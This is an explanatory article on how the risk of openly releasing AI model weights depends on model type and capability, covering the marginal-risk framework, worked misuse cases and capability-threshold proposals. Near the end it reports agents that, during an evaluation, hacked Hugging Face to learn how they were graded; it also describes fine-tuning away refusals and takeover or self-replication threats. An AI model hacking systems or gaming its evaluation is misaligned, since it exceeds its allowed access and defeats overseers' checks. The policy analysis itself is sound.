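# How the danger of releasing an AI model openly depends on its type and capability

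## What open release means and which models it covers

Open release means publishing an AI model so that anyone can download, run and alter it. The alternative is to keep the model on the developer's servers and let people use it remotely. Open release is permanent because nobody can recall the copies. Researchers and governments disagree about whether it is dangerous for all models, for some kinds of model, or only for models above some level of ability. The answer determines whether a rule on open release should cover a small image generator or only the few systems that rival the best in the world.

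### Weights, fine-tuning and safeguards

The developer publishes a very large file of numbers called the model's weights. An AI model turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer, through a long chain of arithmetic, and the weights are the numbers in that chain that are set during training. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, describes weights as the parameters that let a model process inputs and generate outputs. Anyone who has the weights therefore has the working model. The file for Kimi K3, a language model from China that came out in July 2026, takes up 1.56 terabytes, as the programmer Willison (2026) noted in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*.

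Training begins with weights that do nothing useful. A program feeds the model examples, measures how far its outputs fall short, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that shrinks the error:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \, \nabla L(\theta, D)$$

Here θ is all the weights, D is the examples, L is the size of the error on those examples, and η is the length of the step. To train a large language model, developers repeat this step over trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), which costs hundreds of millions of dollars for a leading model.

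Fine-tuning applies the same step to a finished model with a new and far smaller D, usually at a small fraction of the original cost. A developer may use it to teach a model to refuse requests for malware. Someone else who has the weights can use the same computation to gradually remove those refusals by training the model on examples in which it complies.

Refusal training is one example of a safeguard, a measure meant to stop harmful use. Some safeguards are in the model's weights, while others are part of the service around the model, such as filters that screen questions and answers, staff who watch for abuse, and rules that close offenders' accounts. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, point out that anyone running their own copy can switch off the safeguards in the service. Those in the weights take more work to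 remove, but they hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo them in any model, so a developer can only hope to make removal laborious.

### Open-weight, open-source and closed

Most downloadable AI models are accurately called open-weight, although journalists often call every downloadable model "open source". In software, "open source" means that anyone may read, change and reuse the code under a permissive licence. The developers of most downloadable AI models withhold the training data and training code, and many add conditions of use. The European Open Source AI Index, for instance, found downloadable weights for the image generator FLUX.2 but no list of its data sources and no training code. Moonshot AI, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models, required products using the earlier Kimi K2 to display the model's name if they had more than 100 million monthly users or more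 than 20 million dollars in monthly revenue.

Bengio and colleagues describe seven levels of openness, from a model that outsiders cannot access, through chat applications and paid programming interfaces (some of which allow fine-tuning on the developer's terms), to downloadable weights and finally to weights, data and code with no restrictions. For misuse, the most important step is the release of the weights, because a person who has them can strip out a model's refusals without the training data that a scientist would need to trace its bias to the source. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, also define openness by this step. They count a model as open if its weights are widely available, even under a restrictive licence, and as closed otherwise.

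A closed model can become open-weight, but the change can't be reversed. Kimi K3.1 Pro was closed for about its first two weeks. Moonshot sold access to it through its own service from 23 October 2026, then posted the weights in early November.

The argument over such releases goes back to 2019, when OpenAI announced the text generator GPT-2 but at first published only a small version, citing the danger of misuse. It released larger versions in stages and the full model that November. In 2022 Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, a capable image generator that could run on home computers. In February 2023 Meta offered its language model LLaMA only to approved researchers, but the weights leaked online a week after it began taking requests, as Brammer (2023) recounts in *How Does Access Impact Risk?*. Meta let the public download later Llama models under a licence. In January 2025 the Chinese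 company DeepSeek published R1, which performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on a number of tests. That August OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. In June 2026 Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2 became the first Chinese model to reach the global top three on a major benchmark, according to Shen (2026), in *China's Zhipu AI sparks new 'DeepSeek moment' with cost-effective coding model*. Another Chinese model, Kimi K3, followed in July, ranking third overall behind two closed American models, and Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) put the Chinese share of the past year's downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, at 41 percent.

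### Five properties of open-weight models

Kapoor and colleagues named five properties that distinguish open-weight models from closed ones, and proposed a six-step framework for judging how much risk a release adds. Researchers still use the list of properties, for example in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026).

Access is broader, because the developer no longer chooses the users. A licence can exclude certain people or purposes, but it is hard to enforce against someone who already has a copy. Hardware is often the more serious barrier, though how serious depends on the model. The image generator in Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Image Klein* (2026) has 5.6 billion weights. At one byte each, they fill less than 6 gigabytes, which a gaming computer can hold. The file for Kimi K3 is about 280 times as large. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management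 Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) argue that because of such hardware demands, misuse of the largest open-weight models will come mainly from well-resourced actors, who can pay for the computing power and expertise. Their argument is more convincing for fine-tuning than for ordinary use, because a person without a data centre can rent a large model from a company that did not make it. *Comparisons of Large Open Source AI Models*, by the testing company Artificial Analysis, lists more than a dozen firms that run Kimi K3.1 Pro for customers.

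Open models are also easier to customise. Anyone who has the weights can fine-tune the model, shrink it by storing each weight with less precision, or cut parts of it away. People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) describes how AI Singapore worked with Alibaba to adapt the company's open Qwen model to the languages of Southeast Asia, a job that a commercial developer might never have prioritised. But Casper and colleagues count thousands of text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. Tse and colleagues also cite research in which fine-tuning on common, harmless data accidentally weakened a model's refusals.

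Open release also allows local use. A hospital can run an open-weight model on its own machines, so no patient record leaves the building. The same privacy appeals to someone planning a crime, because no company sees the questions.

A developer cannot withdraw a model after releasing it openly. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not do the same for gpt-oss-120b, an open model that Casper and colleagues record at more than 3 million downloads a month. A site like Hugging Face can take a model down, which Bengio and colleagues think is a real obstacle for casual misusers, but a determined person can find a copy elsewhere. If the developer releases a corrected version, it helps only those who choose to install it.

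Finally, open-weight models are hard to monitor. A closed developer can check who its customers are, look for patterns of abuse and shut an account. The developer of an open-weight model can't, by default, see who is using it or how, whether people run it at home, on rented computers or through a specialist host. Open release also makes labels for AI-made content less reliable. A closed service can add a hidden mark to every picture it produces, but a user with the weights can run the model without adding the mark, or fine-tune the model to remove a mark that the developer built in.

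Most of these differences are matters of degree. People trick closed models into harmful answers, closed developers sell fine-tuning, and a specialist host can monitor its customers for an open developer. The exception is that only a closed developer can withdraw its model. A mistaken judgement about a closed model therefore does harm until someone notices, while one about an open model goes on doing harm for as long as the model is useful to anybody.

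### Classes of model

The five properties hold for any model with public weights, but how much harm a particular release makes possible depends first on the kind of model.

General language models are trained mainly on text and can do many kinds of tasks. Kimi K3.1 Pro is a current open-weight example. It has 2.8 trillion weights and uses about 104 billion of them at a time, and Moonshot trained it further for coding, financial research and long-running work as an agent, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). An agent is a model that uses tools to carry out a series of actions, such as running programs and reading the results.

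Narrow generative models produce one kind of output. FLUX 3 Image Klein, released in October 2026, makes and edits pictures, can combine up to ten reference images, and comes with a base version intended for fine-tuning. Its maker employs former core members of Stability AI, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Out of the Black Forest*, so the model descends fairly directly from the 2022 release. Video and voice generators, including those that copy a particular person's speech, belong to the same class.

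Biological design models are narrow generative models too, but they train on DNA, RNA or protein data and predict or propose sequences. Evo 2, which the Arc Institute and its partners released in 2025, can estimate the effect of a change to a stretch of DNA or write a plausible continuation of it. Its makers published the training data and code along with the weights, so it is more open than Kimi or FLUX.

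The classes overlap somewhat. Kimi K3.1 Pro accepts images and can write code that draws three-dimensional scenes, and the FLUX 3 family was trained on video and sound as well as pictures. The classes differ in the range of tasks their models can be used for.

We can't judge how harmful a model's worst misuse would be from how narrow its range of tasks is. A picture generator cannot write malware or plan a burglary, yet Casper and colleagues report that altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse. A biological design model outputs only a string of letters, but the fear is that someone could use it to design a pathogen more dangerous than those in nature. A weak general language model may attempt an enormous range of tasks and be poor at all the harmful ones.

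### Capability as a separate dimension

A model's class determines which tasks it can attempt. Capability, meaning how well it does them, varies widely within each class and must be measured separately. Three methods of measuring it are in common use.

Benchmarks are fixed sets of tasks with an agreed scoring method. Each covers little ground, so analysts combine them. The Epoch Capabilities Index merges 39 benchmarks into one scale, on which Bengio and colleagues estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by less than a year. Kimi K3.1 Pro came closer still at its launch. Willison (2026) reported in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Artificial Analysis gave it 55 on its own index, against 58 for Claude Opus 5.5, then the leading closed model. These scores are easy to produce and compare, but they mostly measure useful work. A high score for repairing software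 suggests skill at attacking it but doesn't measure that skill. The scores also describe the model as its developer released it, but the version that matters for an open release is the one a capable misuser could make from it.

Human uplift studies measure more directly how much a model could help someone cause harm. Researchers give one group of participants a model and another group only the tools they already had, such as a search engine, then set both the same task. The difference in their results is the uplift. Such studies are slow and expensive, and the task has to be a harmless stand-in because researchers cannot ethically ask volunteers to build a weapon. The results can also be inconclusive. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because testing before release could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons, which is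 a much weaker finding than showing that they would.

Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model, is the crudest of the three. For language models, it is usually approximated as six times the number of weights in use at a time, times the number of training tokens. A model that uses 100 billion weights and trains on 30 trillion tokens takes about 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations. Lawmakers find this figure attractive because a developer knows it before training begins, but it is only a loose guide to ability. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which uses 6 billion weights at a time, scores 320 on Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, while Alibaba's flagship Qwen3.8, which uses 95 billion, scores 318. The smaller model would have needed about sixteen times as much training text to match the larger one in compute. Later training also changes a model's ability. Moonshot made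 K3.1 Pro by training K3 further, without enlarging it, and Kimi's launch page for the model (2026) shows a rise from about 56 to 61 percent on the company's internal test of long coding tasks.

The same amount of compute also indicates different levels of capability in different classes of model. A model of protein or DNA sequences can be among the best of its kind with an amount of compute that would produce an unremarkable language model. The United States government accounted for this in its October 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, which set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations for models in general and 10²³, a thousand times lower, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

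## Judging a release by the risk it adds

The executive order of October 2023 also told the US Department of Commerce to report on the benefits and risks of models with public weights. In February 2024 one of the department's agencies asked the public more than 50 questions, and a week later Kapoor and colleagues released their paper. Its 25 authors came from 16 organisations, several of which, such as Meta, Hugging Face and EleutherAI, build or host open-weight models. They thought researchers were talking past each other because each had studied a different part of the path from a model to a harm. They proposed that everyone answer the same question: how much does an open release add to the risk society already faces?

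### Marginal risk

The added risk is the release's marginal risk. Kapoor and colleagues define it in words, and the definition translates directly into a formula:

$$\Delta R = \mathbb{E}[H \mid \text{release}] - \mathbb{E}[H \mid \text{no release}]$$

Here H is the harm that one kind of misuse does over some period, and E marks its expected value, which is the average over everything that might happen, weighted by probability. For many crimes, the expected harm is roughly the number of attempts n, times the chance p that an attempt succeeds, times the damage d from each success. The marginal risk is then

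$$\Delta R = n_1 p_1 d_1 - n_0 p_0 d_0$$

with 1 for the world with the release and 0 for the world without it.

The numbers in this example are invented. Fraudsters in some country make 1,000 serious attempts a year to trick firms with personalised emails. Two percent succeed and each success costs the victim 50,000 dollars, so the expected harm is 1 million dollars a year. A developer then releases an open-weight model that writes convincing emails. Attempts rise to 1,500, but spam filters and careful accountants keep the success rate at 2 percent. The expected harm is now 1.5 million dollars a year, so the marginal risk, meaning the harm beyond what would have happened without the release, is 500,000 dollars a year.

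Suppose the fraudsters used the model in 1,200 of the 1,500 attempts. A researcher who added up the losses from those 1,200 would attribute 1.2 million dollars to the model, more than twice what it added, because most of the fraudsters would have sent an email anyway. Now suppose email companies respond to the release with better filters, and the success rate drops to 1.5 percent. The expected harm falls to 1.125 million dollars, and the marginal risk falls to 125,000 dollars. If the filters improved enough, the marginal risk could be negative.

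One reason to judge a release by the risk it adds is that a restriction can prevent only that added risk. A government that bans the model in the example prevents at most $500,000 of fraud a year, however many criminals would have used it, and also takes the model away from everyone else.

A crime also usually takes more than an AI model. Someone running a disinformation campaign has to maintain plausible accounts and get past the platforms' moderators, which Kapoor and colleagues think probably costs far more than writing the posts. They suggest that information may not be the main obstacle to a biological attack either. A model that makes only the easy part of a crime easier adds little risk. And since people can get round a closed model's safeguards too, keeping a model closed prevents only the harm that those safeguards stop.

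In October 2023, researchers at MIT released a study of what a malicious person could learn from an open-weight language model about making a pathogen capable of causing a pandemic. They concluded that preventing mass harm would require keeping the weights of such models from spreading, but they did not check how much of the same information was on the internet. RAND, a research institute, and OpenAI then ran studies that made the comparison, and neither found that people with a language model did significantly better than people with the internet alone. These results removed much of the support for a ban on releasing weights openly, though they don't prove that the models gave no help at all.

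Several of the same authors had already made this argument in a policy brief, *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023). They called marginal risk the critical question and found quite limited evidence for it. They recommended that governments direct some of their measures at points in the supply chain after the model. They also warned that licensing, or liability for what other people do with a model, would hurt open developers most. It is hard for open developers to take responsibility for how people use their models when they can't see that use.

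### The six steps

Kapoor and colleagues adapted threat modelling to estimate marginal risk. Threat modelling is a method from computer security in which analysts set out who might attack a system, how they would do it and what could stop them. The adapted version has six steps.

1. Identify the threat. The analyst says what the misuse is, how someone would carry it out, and who that person is likely to be. "Cyberattacks" is too broad, because finding flaws in software and writing malware call for separate evidence, and a lone hacker has different methods and resources from a state.
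2. Describe the existing risk, meaning the harm that people already do without open-weight models.
3. Describe the existing defences. These can be technical, such as spam filters, or legal, such as laws against distributing images of child abuse.
4. Look for evidence of added risk. A model may only repeat what is already available, such as facts about a virus that anyone can read on Wikipedia. It may produce something that existing defences already stop, as when a filter catches a phishing email whether a person or a machine wrote it. Or it may produce something that those defences can't handle, such as so many abuse images that the police are unable to keep up.
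5. Ask how easily people could defend against the added risk. Defenders adapt, and they can sometimes use the same models, for example to detect disinformation or test code.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, such as how capable models will become, how cheap they will be to run, and how quickly attackers will adapt.

For the formula, steps 2 and 3 give the expected harm without the release, and steps 4 and 5 give the expected harm with it. The baseline can be the world as it stands, but an analyst can also compare an open release with a closed release of the same model. The analyst must then find out how well the closed model's safeguards work instead of assuming that they do.

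### Two worked cases

Kapoor and colleagues applied the steps to two threats and reached opposite conclusions. The first threat was automated vulnerability detection, the use of software to find flaws in other software that attackers, from lone hackers to states, could exploit. The existing risk was considerable, because a defender has to worry about every flaw while an attacker needs only one that works. Automated tools had also been available to attackers for years. Fuzzers, for example, feed a program huge numbers of odd inputs until something breaks. But existing defences were also substantial. Organisations layer their protections so that a flaw in one layer does not expose the rest, run detection tools on their own software, and pay outsiders who report bugs.

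The authors knew of no case of a criminal successfully using an open-weight model to automate the search. Sellers on the dark web advertised tools that supposedly automated it, but it was unclear whether those tools relied on open-weight models.

They also doubted that keeping models closed would help much. They showed code with a recently discovered flaw to ChatGPT, which is closed, and to Llama 2, which is open. Both models noticed that the code copied data into a block of memory without checking that it would fit. A security engineer and a criminal could type exactly the same request, so a company that monitors its service would struggle to tell them apart. This was a weak test of the models' ability, because finding a flaw in a short extract is much easier than finding one in a large program, but it illustrates well why monitoring is difficult.

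Defending against the added risk looked feasible. Researchers had already used language models to help a popular fuzzer test more of a program's code, and Google was using them to explain what suspicious files do. Defenders also have better access to their own systems than attackers do. The authors concluded that the marginal risk was low. They assumed that defenders would keep better access than attackers to the best tools and invest in using them, and that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence.

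Their other case was altered intimate imagery, in which someone uses software to turn a person's photograph into a sexual image without consent. The perpetrators are typically individuals, or groups on platforms like Reddit and Telegram, who target both public figures and people they know. This harm also predated open-weight models. People had long used Photoshop for it, and by 2020 a Telegram bot built on simpler machine learning had produced more than 100,000 such pictures of women. Existing defences were weak because the software ran on ordinary computers and had spread widely, so victims depended mainly on social media platforms to take the pictures down.

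The evidence of added risk was much stronger for non-consensual intimate images than for vulnerability detection. Over the previous two years, people had made vast numbers of these images with open-weight generators, and several incidents had clearly harmed real people. Once someone has fine-tuned a generator to depict a particular woman and shared it, a person with no skill can make new pictures of her far more easily than with Photoshop. A developer that keeps its model closed can block such requests, but anyone who has a model's weights can remove the block.

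The authors saw few good defences. Many image generators could run on an iPhone or a MacBook, so nobody could realistically stop them from spreading. The authors thought that cracking down on people who distribute the images, or the generators tailored to make them, was feasible and justified. But they were unsure how well new laws would work when people can trade images through anonymous or encrypted channels. Even if every future model had robust safeguards, people could keep misusing the ones already released. The authors judged the marginal risk to be considerable.

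The verdicts differ because of the defences and the evidence, not the existing risk, since both harms were common before open-weight models. A software company can use the same model as an attacker to find and repair a flaw first, whereas a woman can't use an image generator to stop someone from making fake pictures of her. Keeping a model closed can also do more to prevent fake pictures than to prevent attacks on software. A closed service will often answer a request to find a flaw in some code, because the request may well be innocent, but a closed image service can refuse to undress a real person, because the picture is itself the harm.

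The conclusion about vulnerability detection was also more likely to go out of date, because it would no longer hold if models became so good at finding and exploiting flaws that defenders could not keep up. The conclusion about intimate imagery did not depend on further progress, since the generators of 2024 were already good enough to do the damage.

### Seven earlier studies

Kapoor and colleagues also used the steps to grade earlier research. They chose one study for each of seven kinds of misuse and judged whether it addressed each step fully, partly or not at all.

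| Misuse studied | Threat | Existing risk | Existing defences | Evidence of added risk | Ease of defending | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted phishing | Full | Partial | Absent | Absent | Partial | Absent |
| Malware | Partial | Absent | Partial | Absent | Partial | Absent |
| Disinformation | Full | Partial | Absent | Absent | Partial | Full |
| Biological weapons | Full | Absent | Partial | Absent | Absent | Absent |
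| Voice-cloning scams | Full | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Full |
| Altered intimate imagery | Full | Partial | Absent | Partial | Partial | Absent |
| Child sexual abuse images | Full | Full | Full | Full | Full | Full |

Six of the seven studies were incomplete. Nearly all described the threat clearly, but four gave no evidence of added risk and two gave only some. In the disinformation study, Musser showed that language models could make propaganda cheaper to write, but did not examine how much demand there was for such text, whether it would influence anyone, or whether open models would help propagandists get past the platforms' defences. The MIT biological study scored worst, with nothing on four of the six steps.

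The one complete study, by Thiel, Stroebel and Portnoff, examined computer-generated images of child sexual abuse. As a baseline, they found that less than 1 percent of the abuse material on the forums they examined was photorealistic and computer-generated. They then showed that most of the generated images came from versions of Stable Diffusion, explained why watermarks had not helped, and assessed the extra burden on moderators and police. Their work shows that researchers could meet the standard for an image generator when the harm was already visible.

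Kapoor and colleagues point out that a study can be incomplete without being flawed, although it then doesn't show by itself that open release adds risk. They gave Lakatos's study of intimate imagery partial marks for its evidence of added risk, yet rated that same risk as considerable in their own worked example. Their sample is also small, and they did not require a study to have compared open models with anything else. Their review therefore supports the claim that nobody had yet demonstrated the danger of open language models, which is weaker than the claim that the models were safe.

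The difference matters for policy because Kapoor and colleagues place the burden of proof on those who want restrictions. They advise governments to fund research while the evidence is uncertain, and to consider further measures, such as strengthening the defenses of likely targets, once someone has shown that the marginal risk is significant. This order is sensible for a product that a company can withdraw, but proof that an open-weight model adds significant risk may come only after its release, when the developer can no longer withdraw it.

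### The 2024 contrast between language models and image or voice generators

In May 2024 two of the paper's authors, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, distinguished more sharply between kinds of model. They wrote in Princeton Engineering's *Is AI too dangerous to release openly?* (2024) that they had found very little evidence that open language models could help criminals more than closed models, or even than tools that don't use AI. They thought the evidence suggested that AI helped cybersecurity defenders more than attackers. But they said open image and voice generators had already been shown to pose significant risk compared with closed ones.

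Their example was sexual images of real people. When users made nude pictures of the singer Taylor Swift with a closed Microsoft model, the company quickly fixed the problem. No developer could do the same for the many offshoots of Stable Diffusion. The example supports the claim about images well, but the essay has no comparable case for voices. In the review three months earlier, they had found only minimal comparison between open voice-cloning tools and closed ones. Their conclusion about voice generators was therefore much less secure.

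The blog post *Are open foundation models actually more risky than closed ones?*, which accompanied the December 2023 policy brief, had drawn the same contrast. It called the evidence on biological and cyber risks overstated, but noted that open models had already produced vast amounts of intimate imagery and child abuse material.

Narayanan and Kapoor judged the two kinds of model very differently but opposed restrictions on releasing either. They opposed restricting language models because the added risk was unproven. They accepted that image generators added risk, but thought that controlling the models would not work because they had become so cheap to train and run that there were too many potential offenders to police. They considered regulation of misuse more justified and easier to enforce, for instance through a crackdown on the platforms that people use to distribute intimate images.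 On this view, a limit on release is justified only if the marginal risk is high and the limit would reduce it without unacceptable downsides.

The essay compares types of model, but capability accounts for part of the difference in risk. Narayanan and Kapoor noted that open language models were then a step behind the leading closed ones. By their estimate, Llama 2 had cost under 5 million dollars to train, while GPT-4 reportedly cost more than 100 million. Image generators were already good enough to make convincing pictures of real people. If the open language models of 2024 added little risk partly because they were not very good, later ones might add more. Narayanan and Kapoor said that the gap was likely to close or narrow and that researchers should keep re-evaluating the risks.

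### What the authors have said since

In October 2024 Bommasani, Kapoor, Narayanan and others again wrote, in *Science*, that the evidence of marginal risk was limited for many threats. Princeton Engineering reported that they did not take this to mean that open models were harmless, and that they accepted closed models as the best solution in some areas. Bommasani told Tech Brew (2024) the same month that studies by OpenAI, RAND and the UK's AI Safety Institute had generally found that AI models gave someone seeking a biological weapon no statistically significant advantage over a search engine. Newer models, such as OpenAI's o1, had not yet materially changed that evidence.

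Two years later, the 2024 verdict of low cyber risk looked much less secure. In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) notes that the UK's institute, by then renamed the AI Security Institute, estimated in July 2026 that leading open-weight models were only four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities. That September, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) wrote in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* that they had underestimated how quickly AI could improve in areas such as cybersecurity, and had paid too little attention to how unevenly its abilities develop across tasks. They now called cyberattacks an urgent risk, because AI agents can carry them out on their own. The 2024 verdict had rested on the assumption that better AI would not tip the balance towards attackers. Kapoor and Narayanan were not certain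 that better agents would do so, but thought the possibility strong enough to justify urgent action.

They have not concluded that governments should restrict open-weight models. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, also from 2026, they argue for resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand attacks and recover from them. For cybersecurity, improving resilience includes using AI to look for weaknesses in schools, hospitals and power grids, and paying experts to report bugs in them. For biology, it includes better screening of orders for synthetic DNA and tracking who obtains dangerous materials. These measures work whether an attacker uses an open model, a closed one or none at all.

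But their argument against restrictions has changed. In 2024 they relied mainly on the lack of evidence that open language models added risk. In the Knight essay they accept that the spread of AI may upset the balance between attackers and defenders, and that the transition will not be smooth by default. They now stress that restrictions would achieve too little. Limiting access might help in the short run, but open models are only months behind closed ones, so attackers would soon have similar capabilities. They argue that to gain more than a few months, governments would need wide powers to license models and control what AI research people can share.

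Kapoor and Narayanan cite fuzzers and similar tools as evidence that society can adapt. These tools have found flaws faster than any human for years, and anyone can download them. Defenders adopted them and software became safer. The precedent is encouraging but incomplete, because a fuzzer only finds flaws and a person has to carry out the rest of the attack, whereas the agents that worry Kapoor and Narayanan can do the rest as well. They also acknowledge that some earlier transitions were painful. In the early years of the internet, for example, 15-year-olds could take down major shopping sites and search engines.

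### Limits of the framework

Kapoor and colleagues never presented the six steps as a complete method for deciding whether to release a model. The steps include no way to weigh the added risk against the added benefits, or to count what people lose when a developer keeps a model closed. In the invented fraud example, $500,000 of extra fraud might be acceptable if the model saved honest firms $5 million a year, and unacceptable if it saved them almost nothing. As with the harms, only the added benefits would count, so any savings those firms could have got from a closed model would have to be subtracted.

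The framework also covers only threats that somebody has thought of. Each analysis deals with one threat, so the total for a release would be a sum:

$$\Delta R_{\text{total}} = \sum_i \Delta R_i$$

A threat that nobody has identified in effect counts as zero in the sum. Researchers can add it when they discover it, but the weights may have been public for years by then. Users may also have fine-tuned the model or connected it to tools that did not exist when the developer assessed it. The paper warned that a low marginal risk today does not guarantee a low one later. Critics add that even correctly measured small risks can accumulate over many releases.

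Some responses also require different organisations to cooperate. To reduce intimate imagery, for example, the developers of open image generators would have to work with social media companies and with sites such as CivitAI, where people share customised models. The framework can help them see that need, but it cannot make them cooperate.

Finally, Kapoor and colleagues considered only intentional misuse. In a footnote, they set aside AI takeover scenarios as speculative. Their focus on misuse also leaves out smaller accidents in which an AI agent does damage that no user intended. Kapoor and Narayanan describe a 2026 incident in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents got internet access during an evaluation and hacked Hugging Face to find out how they were being graded. OpenAI itself was running the agents, so the incident is not evidence about open release. But someone running an open-weight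 model could have a similar accident, and an analyst who began by looking for a malicious person would miss it.

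## Restricting open release above a capability threshold

Kapoor and colleagues wanted evidence that a release adds significant risk before governments restrict it. Other researchers think waiting for evidence fails for the most capable models, because nobody can recall the weights once it arrives. They accept open release for most models but oppose it above some level of capability. They disagree a good deal about where that level is, and lawmakers have found it hard to define the level in a rule.

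### The 2023 argument

Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) argued in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* that openness had so far brought large net benefits for most software and AI, but that this might soon stop being true for some models that perform a broad range of cognitive tasks, often as well as a person or better. They worried about extreme harms, such as a new biological weapon or a cyberattack that shuts down critical infrastructure. They thought the models of 2023 were arguably not yet capable of these, so their argument concerned what developers should do with later models.

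With ordinary software, publishing the code usually helps defenders more than attackers, because many people look for bugs, the maintainers fix them, and users install the fixes. Seger and colleagues expected this advantage to disappear as AI models became more capable. An attacker who has the weights can remove the safeguards, add dangerous abilities by fine-tuning, and search for weaknesses that would be hard to find without the weights. Defenders need far more time and money to find a flaw in a model than in ordinary software, and often there is no simple fix. Even when the developer has a fix, a criminal who benefits from the flaw will keep the old version.

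Later evidence supports the claim about safeguards. Casper (2025), in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, reported that the best techniques for making safeguards hard to remove withstood at most a couple of hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning. A developer who tests a model only with its safeguards intact therefore learns little about what others can make from it. For this reason, Seger and colleagues wanted risk assessments to cover fine-tuned versions too.

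Seger and colleagues also thought developers could provide much of what people value in openness by other means. A developer could give outside researchers and auditors structured access, meaning deeper access than the public has to a model that stays on the developer's servers. It could also release a model in stages and watch for trouble, or give the public a say in how it develops and governs its models. They admitted that each of these has shortcomings. Structured access is most convincing as a way to let auditors examine a model, because a company can vet a short list of them. It does much less to spread control over AI, since a company that grants access can also take it away.

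Seger and colleagues did not say how capable a model must be before its weights should stay private. They wanted developers, standards bodies and open-source communities to set that threshold together, and governments to enforce it through liability, licences or fines when the stakes were high enough. They also expected the threshold to change, because a model that is too dangerous to release one year may become safe to release once society has better defences.

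### Greenblatt's estimate of the cost

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, a closed model, and said it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training to make biological and other weapons of mass destruction. In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research estimated that open-weight models that really had this ability would cause about 100,000 more deaths a year in expectation. He was comparing this with a world where no such model is open and closed models have good safeguards against helping with bioweapons.

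Nearly all of the 100,000 comes from a small chance of a very large disaster. Greenblatt took COVID-19, which he put at about 30 million deaths, as the typical case. If Δp is the yearly chance of such a pandemic that the open models add, then

$$\Delta p = \frac{100{,}000}{30{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.33\%$$

or one extra pandemic every 300 years. But Greenblatt wrote that the added chance was "somewhat more than 0.1%" a year. At exactly 0.1 percent the expected toll is 30,000 deaths a year, less than a third of his figure. The numbers fit together if the average engineered pandemic would be a good deal deadlier than COVID. At 0.15 percent a year, for example, it would have to kill about 67 million people. Greenblatt does say that the harm is heavy-tailed, meaning that rare extreme events make up much of the average, but he doesn't give the calculation. His 100,000 is therefore a rough order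 of magnitude.

He thought the largest uncertainty was how many bioterrorists are even slightly competent. He also worried that one widely reported attack might increase that number by inspiring others, as mass shootings do in the United States.

To compare the deaths with economic benefits, Greenblatt valued each life at $1 million to $10 million, which gives a cost of $100 billion to $1 trillion a year, or roughly 0.1 to 1 percent of the world's economic output. He doubted that publishing the weights would add that much more to the economy than selling access to the same model. With the lower toll of 30,000 deaths, the cost falls to $30 billion to $300 billion a year, and his doubt is less persuasive at the bottom of that range.

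### Why Greenblatt would not campaign against release

On these numbers alone, releasing such a model would be a mistake. Greenblatt nevertheless thought the benefits probably outweighed the deaths, because he was much more worried about AI systems taking control from humans. He put the chance of that at roughly 30 percent, and expected about 20 percent of humanity to die from AI takeover and other causes.

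Open weights could reduce that risk by letting safety researchers outside the big companies fine-tune a model however they like, study a version that never refuses, and look at its internal calculations. He also thought open models make the public and governments more aware of what AI can do.

By his numbers, the reduction would not have to be large. The expected toll from later AI would be 20 percent of 8 billion people, or 1.6 billion deaths. A year of open release that caused 100,000 deaths would prevent more deaths than it caused if it lowered that toll by more than about 0.006 percent.

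Nobody can measure an effect that small, or be sure that it helps rather than harms. Greenblatt conceded that open weights also help outsiders make AI more capable in general, which probably raises the risk of takeover. He did not fully justify his view that the help to safety research outweighs this. The argument also depends heavily on how likely takeover is. If the expected toll were a thousand times lower, at 1.6 million deaths, open release would have to prevent more than 6 percent of them for the argument to hold.

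Greenblatt did not recommend releasing these models. He called doing so "a large tax in blood" for an uncertain benefit, and thought a company making the choice alone would be acting aggressively. An impartial, legitimate body, such as a representative citizens' assembly, would have more right to make it. But he thought people who worry mainly about takeover should not campaign against such releases, partly because open models are popular and the fight would use up political capital. He wanted them to press companies to keep their existing safety promises, to remove virology from the training data of open models, and to lobby for stricter screening of DNA orders.

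He also said that the benefits of open weights would be much smaller if companies gave outside safety researchers better access to closed models, as Seger and colleagues recommended. Part of the disagreement is therefore about whether companies will provide that access.

### Where Greenblatt would put the threshold

Greenblatt thought open release would probably become harmful overall once models could significantly speed up AI research, perhaps by making algorithmic progress 1.5 times as fast. He thought the same of models capable of autonomous replication and adaptation, meaning that they could acquire computers, copy themselves onto them and keep running without human help. He was less certain about models that could speed up the development of new biological weapons, as opposed to helping amateurs make known ones, but thought releasing such models would probably be bad too. He also opposed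 releases that would reveal important training methods to competitors who lacked them.

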